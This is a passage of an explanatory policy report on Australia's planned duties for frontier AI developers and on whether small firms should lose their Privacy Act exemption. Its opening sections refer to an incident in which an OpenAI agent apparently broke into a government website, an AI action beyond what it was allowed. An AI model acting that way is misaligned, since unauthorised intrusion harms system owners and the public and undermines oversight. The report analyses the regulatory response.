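A new regulator would enforce the duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that breach them. The AI Safety Institute would do the independent evaluations of the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would therefore deal with companies that refused to cooperate.

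The review also recommended looking at the criminal law. One option is a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies that fail to prevent bribery of foreign officials. Prosecutors presumably wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

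The recommendations are weaker than the announcement because they call only for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit and to explore options for criminal law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they create no new duty. If another agent broke into a government website now, its developer would have the same legal duties OpenAI had in June.

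### What the government hasn't decided

Reports differ on the timetable. In July, CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) said the standards would pass by early 2027, whereas Information Age expected the government only to introduce them by then. In November, Reuters reported that the government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) says the government hasn't set a date. Introduction in 2027 is the safer assumption. The duties would start later, since new laws often give companies time to prepare.

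Parliament may also change the plan. It set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, and *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) says the committee's recommendations may influence AI regulation for years.

There is also no precise definition of a frontier AI company. The phrase "the most advanced models" could cover only the five or six best-known developers or several dozen. The government could define these companies by the computing power used to train their models, as the European Union does for some of its rules, or by their revenue or their models' tested ability. A threshold based on today's best models would need regular updating, because cheaper models soon catch up.

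The size of the penalties is also undecided. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI quoted in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), thinks the proposed digital duty of care for social media companies may be a guide. Its maximum fine would be $109.2 million. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue, or $400 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

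### Reactions

Shen warns that lower fines would look too lenient, but very high ones might discourage AI companies from investing in Australia, a small market they could leave. The government wants that investment and has presented the six duties partly as a way to attract it by building trust.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that fines will work, because the companies are so wealthy. He wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. The offence the review recommends would apply to companies, not the people who run them. Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the Medicare incident, but the Guardian reported that the company won't face criminal penalties. Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether the new laws would have covered the incident.

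The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, is more concerned about who will do the testing. It wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who evaluate high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. The concern is fair because AI companies also want to hire people who can test a frontier model properly. When the government announced the AI Safety Institute, Microsoft Australia's national security officer, Mark Anderson, said independent and expert advice would be critical to effective rules, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

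Alex Hawke, then shadow industry minister, wanted Australians to be protected from AI's risks and helped to gain its benefits, but in commenting on the institute he accused the government of mixed messages. That criticism has some force, because the policy has since changed direction at least once more. A supplier that started preparing for the guardrails in 2024 would have found them abandoned the next year.

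### Would a small firm hear about a faulty model?

The developer duty most useful to a small firm would be incident reporting. Suppose a developer discovers that its model often describes dangerous mail rules as harmless, the mistake that cost the architecture practice $180,000. The thief took three weeks to use the forwarded emails. If the developer told the government within three days and ASD's ACSC published a warning that week, the IT provider would have time to check the rule. If the warning took 29 days, the time OpenAI took between recording the Medicare incident and sending its email, it would arrive after the money was gone.

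But the developer might not have to report that fault. The review's examples of what to report are "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents", such as an agent breaking into a website, whereas a model that misreads a mail rule has made an ordinary mistake. The architecture practice could expect a warning only if the bill defined an incident broadly, perhaps to include a known error that puts many customers at risk.

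The announced duty is also to notify the government, and it does not mention customers or victims. If a developer's agent got into the bookkeeping practice's client portal, the practice might have to wait for a government agency to tell it. The practice would need to know quickly, because it might have its own duty to assess a data breach if the agent saw payroll details. A requirement to tell the affected business directly would be a simple addition to the bill.

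#### Suppliers that build on someone else's model

The plan probably wouldn't cover many of the companies that sell AI security tools to small firms. A 15-person Melbourne company that builds an alert tool on OpenAI's model doesn't develop one of the most advanced models, so it wouldn't be a frontier AI company under the government's current description. OpenAI would have duties for the model, but the Melbourne company writes the tool's instructions, chooses which logs it reads and decides whether it can act without approval. A model could pass every government test and still give bad advice in a product that doesn't supply it with the mail rules.

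The gap could be wider if the supplier uses a model that anyone can download. The plan covers frontier companies that seek to operate in Australia, and the model's developer may not operate here. The duties might then apply to neither the developer nor the supplier.

On paper, the abandoned guardrails would have done more here, because they would have required companies throughout the supply chain to share information about risks. They would also have created more work for small suppliers, and perhaps for some small firms that use AI. The November plan avoids this by concentrating on a few large developers.

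#### No new right to compensation

None of the six duties gives a customer a right to compensation. If the regulator won a $100 million penalty against a developer, the money would go to the government. The architecture practice would still have to rely on its contracts, the Australian Consumer Law and its insurance, and the supplier's liability cap would be as uncertain as before. The government could add to the bill a right to sue like the one the Australian Consumer Law gives for misleading conduct.

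The plan could still help a customer prove a case. If a developer promised in its published safety framework to test each model against prompt injection and didn't, a firm that relied on that promise might have a claim for misleading conduct. Independent test results could show that the developer knew about a weakness.

The review recommended exploring protections for developers that report incidents promptly, similar to those that already cover ransom reports. Developers would probably report more, but the architecture practice might not be able to use a developer's report as evidence in court. It would then have to get the same facts from the developer's own records.

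Until there is a law, a firm can ask its IT provider which model each security tool uses and where the supplier sends security notices. They often go to the email address someone entered at sign-up, which in a ten-person firm might belong to an employee who left last year. Even at Services Australia, which has a security team working around the clock, OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours.

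## Should small firms carry the same duties as large ones?

A removals company with ten staff and a turnover of $1.8 million a year keeps the old and new addresses of 4,000 customers, a few of whom moved to escape a violent partner. Because of the small business exemption, the Privacy Act doesn't require the company to protect those addresses, or to warn anyone if a thief copies them. But the whole Act applies to a tile wholesaler that turns over $5 million and holds little more than builders' work phone numbers.

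Suppose the removals company relies on an AI security tool that its IT provider set up. The tool labels an overseas login to the booking system as routine travel, nobody checks, and a thief copies the customer list. The duties planned for frontier AI companies probably wouldn't help those customers. People who want to end the exemption say the company should have to secure the list and tell customers about the theft. Small-business groups reply that a ten-person firm can't comply with rules designed for much larger organisations.

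### The case for ending the exemption

The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) made the main argument in 2007. Its *Discussion Paper proposal* explains that the risk to privacy depends mainly on what a business does, what information it holds and how it handles that information, rather than on its size. The removals company and the tile wholesaler are fair examples.

The ALRC also argued on trade grounds that ending the exemption would bring Australia into line with comparable countries and help it win "adequacy" status, the European Union's recognition that another country's law protects personal data well enough. The technology industry's association, AIIA (2024), also called the exemption anomalous. Many of its members already have to comply with the Act, so they would lose little if smaller competitors had to as well.

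In February 2023, the Privacy Act Review recommended removing the small business exemption, a change the OAIC had supported. National Law Review's *Breaking Down Privacy Act Review Report 3* lists four conditions attached to the recommendation. The government would first have to analyse the impact, develop support for small firms, consult them on how best to comply (perhaps through a special code), and be satisfied that they were able to comply. The last condition could delay the change indefinitely, because few owners prepare for rules that don't yet apply to them.

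SmartCompany reported that in September 2023 the government agreed in principle to remove the small business exemption from privacy law, citing privacy risks in the digital environment. However, the 2026 draft privacy Bill leaves the exemption in place.

The public mostly favours the change. In a 2026 OAIC survey of 1,504 adults, 80% wanted small businesses to handle personal information in the same way as larger ones and government agencies, up from 77% in 2023 and 71% in 2020. But the question didn't mention cost or offer a lighter set of rules, so the result is weak evidence of which duties people would choose for a removals company.

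### Why small-business groups object

The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (COSBOA) wants to keep the exemption. In its September 2025 submission on the Productivity Commission's inquiry *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it called the current Act prescriptive and said that complying would be a major expense for firms under $3 million. It added that many exempt firms already protect customers' data because a breach would hurt their reputation. That incentive is weaker than it sounds, because if nobody has to tell the removals company's customers about the theft, its reputation may not suffer at all.

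COSBOA's complaint that the threshold has never kept up with inflation is stronger. Prices have nearly doubled since the exemption began in 2001, so an indexed threshold would now be close to $6 million. Inflation has been narrowing the exemption for 25 years without a decision by Parliament to narrow it.

Another objection is that the rules overlap. The Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman (ASBFEO) is a federal office that advocates for small firms. In *The proposed removal of the small business exemption from the Privacy Act* (2023), ASBFEO points to separate state laws on health records and surveillance devices and asks the government to harmonise them. In early 2026, Dynamic Business reported COSBOA's concern about new rules in New South Wales on union access to employers' digital systems. COSBOA's chair, Matthew Addison, pointed out that small firms often keep customer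 data, employee records and operational systems together, so giving someone access to one can expose the others. An AI security tool with access to all three creates the same problem.

Small-business representatives disagree about whether to remove the exemption. As Ombudsman, Bruce Billson supported removing it and said a blanket exemption was "not credible" (ASBFEO, 2023). He also thought it impractical to apply the full set of principles to small firms, when even big businesses have to decipher them. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry opposed any weakening of the exemption. Its *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* describes such a change as "unwarranted, damaging and inadvisable".

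COSBOA and its opponents may disagree less than they appear to. COSBOA's 2025 submission says the main aims for small firms should be to keep customer data secure and to hold it no longer than necessary, which are the two duties in APP 11. The dispute is then largely about the other twelve principles, and about whether even these two duties should be legally binding on small firms.

### What would it cost?

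*Amending Australia's Privacy Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says removing the small business exemption would affect 2.3 million small businesses, or 95% of all businesses. COSBOA counts more than 1.1 million sole traders among those affected.

The most detailed public estimates of compliance costs are almost 20 years old. The federal Office of Small Business produced one in October 2007, and the ALRC then hired a consultancy, Applied Economics, to check it. The ALRC's *Compliance costs* sets out both the estimate and the check.

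| | Office of Small Business | Applied Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses affected | 1,805,000 | 1,685,000 |
| Start-up cost for each | $842 | $225 |
| Ongoing cost for each, per year | $924 | $301 |
| Total cost | $3.186 billion | $0.88 billion |

The totals match the start-up cost plus one year of ongoing costs. Both estimates cover the same 11 tasks, such as training staff, handling complaints and writing a privacy policy. They differ mostly in how many firms would need to spend money on each task. The Office of Small Business assumed that every firm would print 500 colour flyers of its privacy policy for $499. Applied Economics thought only 5% would and the rest could use a website or an office printer, which brought the average cost down to $30.

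Applied Economics' figures are more realistic for the whole economy but too low for a ten-person firm. Its average for staff training was $34, not $89 as in the other estimate, because most of the businesses it counted had no employees. A firm with staff would still pay about $89. In 2007, ACCI put the cost of setting up even a simple privacy regime at $3,500, including $2,500 for a lawyer to draft the policy. But the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a legal advocacy group, said that small community organisations already under the Act had coped without extra funding.

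None of these figures is much use for judging the cost today. A lockable filing cabinet and a paper shredder make up 45% of the Office of Small Business's estimate of start-up costs. Neither estimate includes multi-factor authentication, assessing a data breach or having someone read an AI tool's alerts. Ringing the person named in every alert would cost the bookkeeping practice about $450 a year, roughly as much as Applied Economics' entire estimate of ongoing costs after adjusting for inflation.

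The government has paid for newer modelling, but COSBOA's *Small business secures reprieve on privacy law obligations* (2024) criticised it for not releasing the results. *Well August was disappointing, huh?* (2024), by the privacy consultancy Salinger Privacy, repeated rumours that difficulty in quantifying the economic impact had held up the reforms in Cabinet. It also said that leaving the Act unchanged has a cost. At the removals company, that cost would fall mainly on customers, but the 2007 and 2008 estimates counted only costs to businesses.

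### Why advice for large organisations fits small firms badly

The objection about skills is better supported than the one about cost. Tam, Rao and Hall (2021), in *The Good, The Bad and The Missing*, reviewed what was known about cyber security in Australian businesses with fewer than 20 employees. Their search for earlier literature reviews returned 2,759 papers. Only one was very relevant and three were partly relevant, and none treated small businesses as a separate group.

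Much of the evidence about small firms came from larger ones. One widely used report on data breaches based its cost estimate for "smaller organisations" on firms with 500 to 1,000 employees. Surveys of small firms produced very different results. In a survey by ASD's ACSC, 62% reported having experienced an incident, compared with 8.7% of businesses with up to four employees and 13.4% of those with five to 19 in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' survey. Tam and colleagues thought this reflected how hard it is to reach small firms and get comparable answers. Owners also can't report attacks they never noticed, and online surveys tend to attract people who are comfortable with technology.

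Large organisations catch stealthy attacks by monitoring their networks, which few small firms could afford in 2021. Nearly half of small firms spent less than $500 a year on cyber security. These firms didn't have the staff, money or systems to follow advice such as "review your logs".

A subscription can now include monitoring for about $40 per user per month, and ASD's ACSC has published an AI guide for small business. Spending seems to have changed much less, given that auDA's latest median was $500. The removals company can now afford a tool that monitors for attacks, but it still has nobody who can tell when the tool is wrong. It could easily meet a legal duty to "monitor effectively" on paper, but would struggle to do so in practice.

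### Duties that depend on the data

One compromise is to base a firm's duties on the risk posed by the data it holds. ASBFEO recommended this in 2023, along with an online tool where owners would enter what information they collect and see which principles apply.

This would work well for the removals company. Its list of new addresses could put someone in danger, so it would have to secure the list and report its theft, while a café that holds only first names and coffee orders might have almost nothing to do. Deciding which group a firm belongs to is harder. The café may also have a folder of job applications with passport scans, and its AI email filter reads the whole mailbox. The anti-money-laundering change of July 2026 already applies the Act to only part of a small firm's information, and even professional advisers disagreed about which part.

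A simpler version would make COSBOA's two aims legal duties for every firm, and add a duty to tell people about a serious breach. Nobody would have to classify the business first. The standard of reasonable security would still depend on the data, as it does now under APP 11, so the café wouldn't need the same protection as the removals company.

Under a proposal in the Productivity Commission's August 2025 interim report, a business could have met its privacy obligations by acting in people's best interests instead of following the detailed rules. COSBOA was encouraged by the idea of an alternative pathway. The Privacy Commissioner called the pathway "unworkable" if it let businesses withhold basic protections, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of November 2025 briefing notes. The OAIC also told the inquiry that the proposal would create more uncertainty for businesses.

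Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies* suggested that a broad "fair and reasonable" test might suit only small firms, with larger ones still following the APPs. That would spare the removals company a lot of paperwork, but its owner wouldn't know whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI's "routine travel" label and would probably have to pay someone to find out. A flexible rule is cheapest for a business that has a lawyer to interpret it, so a ten-person firm may be better off with a short list of things to do.

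### A safe harbour or a certificate

A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal consequences if it met a named standard before the attack. Ohio's, which dates from 2018, lets a business defend a negligence claim over a data breach by showing that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Texas passed a safe harbour law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Those with fewer than 20 have simpler requirements, such as password policies and staff training. The Texas law protects businesses only from exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. Australian courts rarely award those for carelessness, so copying the law would achieve little here.

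Exempt firms have few privacy duties, so a safe harbour would matter most as part of a deal that brought small firms under the Act and spared those that met the standard from penalties. ASBFEO proposed a looser arrangement, in which the OAIC would treat small firms' breaches in the first two years as unintentional and not penalise them. This would protect a firm that had ignored its IT provider's warnings as much as one that had made an honest mistake.

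For the removals company, much would depend on the details of the standard. Requiring multi-factor authentication might have made the stolen password useless, but if the standard required only "threat detection software", the company could comply by installing the tool and never reading an alert. A good standard for small firms would also specify who reviews the alerts and which actions the AI may take alone. A safe harbour should protect the firm from penalties without removing its duty to tell customers, because the woman whose new address has leaked needs to know about the leak however careful the company was.

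Certification could provide the proof. Australia already has a private standard for small and medium businesses, SMB1001, with five levels. At the lower levels a director declares that the firm complies, and the top levels require an outside audit. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five basic controls, including updates and access control. The British government says organisations with those controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This is encouraging, though firms that seek a certificate were probably already more careful.

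A certificate would save the removals company time if a corporate customer or an insurer accepted it in place of a questionnaire. It would be weaker evidence about the AI tool, because the tool may change with every update during the year the certificate is valid, and because a director who can't judge the tool can't reliably declare that it works.

### Moving duties to software makers and IT providers

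Small firms mostly use the same few email, booking and accounting products, so one change by a software maker can protect thousands of them. Natasha Slater, a policy director at the communications software company Twilio, said in Dynamic Business' *Let's talk* in November 2026 that "responsibility should follow control and capacity", and that platforms have far more of both than the small businesses using them. Twilio is itself a platform, so her argument would give it more responsibility, though it would also gain if owners chose suppliers by their compliance work.

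The 2026 draft privacy Bill could have the opposite effect if Parliament also ended the exemption. The draft distinguishes between controllers and processors, so the supplier would be directly responsible for only two of the principles, on openness and security, and its customer for the rest. The Attorney-General's Department explains that this split applies only when the Act covers both businesses. While the removals company is exempt, an AI supplier covered by the Act has to meet all the principles for the information it holds. If the Act covered the removals company too, much of that responsibility would move from the supplier to a firm of ten people.

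The Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman warned in 2023 that small firms often believe their software provider is responsible for privacy, and that splitting responsibility between the two could confuse these firms or put them off useful software. Parliament could avoid this by leaving suppliers with full responsibility when the customer is small and had no say in the terms.

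Another difficulty with moving duties to IT providers is that many of them are small too. A provider with eight staff and $2 million in turnover may be exempt, even though it holds administrator passwords for 40 clients. There is a good argument for covering such providers whatever their turnover, as the Act already does for health services. The removals company's provider would then have to take reasonable steps to secure any customer information it holds.

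The most useful duty for software makers might be to make their products safe by default. Australia already bans shared default passwords on most smart devices. A similar rule could require providers of booking systems and email services to turn on multi-factor authentication and keep login records for a year, so the owner wouldn't have to find the settings. Subscriptions might cost a little more. The removals company would still have to contact its customers after a breach, because it knows who they are and which of them may be in danger.

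### The help on offer

Free support is the one thing both sides want more of. Cyber Wardens, which COSBOA leads, offers online training so that someone in each small business knows the basics of cyber security. In its 2023 budget, the federal government gave the program $23.4 million over three years. The national cyber security strategy, released that November, added $11 million for the Small Business Cyber Resilience Service and $7.2 million for a self-assessment called a cyber health check. Through the resilience service, the charity IDCARE helps small firms prepare for and recover from attacks.

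The total is $41.6 million, or about $18 for each of the 2.3 million businesses that removing the exemption would affect. Counts of completed courses and calls for help don't show whether a firm is safer. No public evaluation appears to compare attacks on firms that used these programs with attacks on similar firms that didn't.

The training could teach someone at the removals company to question an unexpected login, and the health check might reveal that multi-factor authentication was off. IDCARE could help after the theft. None of the three would test whether the AI tool reads the company's logins correctly.

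COSBOA also wants tax incentives, including a permanent instant write-off for assets worth up to $150,000. The write-off would help a firm buy new computers but do little for AI security, because a business can generally already deduct a monthly subscription, and staff time is scarcer than money.

The OAIC told the government that it would pilot a self-assessment tool for data breaches in 2025–26 and, if funded, could follow it with tools for writing privacy policies and collection notices (OAIC, 2025). Businesses evidently need the data breach tool, because 211 of the 1,113 breach notifications the OAIC received in 2024 weren't required.

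Limited funding for the OAIC is a serious constraint on any wider reform. The OAIC received no extra money to regulate the roughly 120,000 businesses it expected the anti-money-laundering changes to bring under the Act. According to IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land*, it has funding for 175 staff in 2026–27, one fewer than the year before. If the Act covered all 2.3 million small businesses, there would be about 13,000 for every OAIC employee, and some of those employees work on freedom of information instead. Without a much bigger budget, the OAIC could offer most small firms little more than a website, and careless firms would soon learn that nobody was checking their compliance.

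The national cyber security strategy is in its second phase, which runs from 2026 to 2028 and is meant to raise cyber security across the whole economy. The first phase laid foundations, such as the ransom reporting law. While preparing for the second, Home Affairs asked which existing standards could help small businesses. Choosing one would be practical because insurers, banks and government buyers could then accept the same certificate. The strategy doesn't bind any firm, so the removals company would still have no legal duty to protect its customers' addresses unless Parliament changed the Privacy Act.
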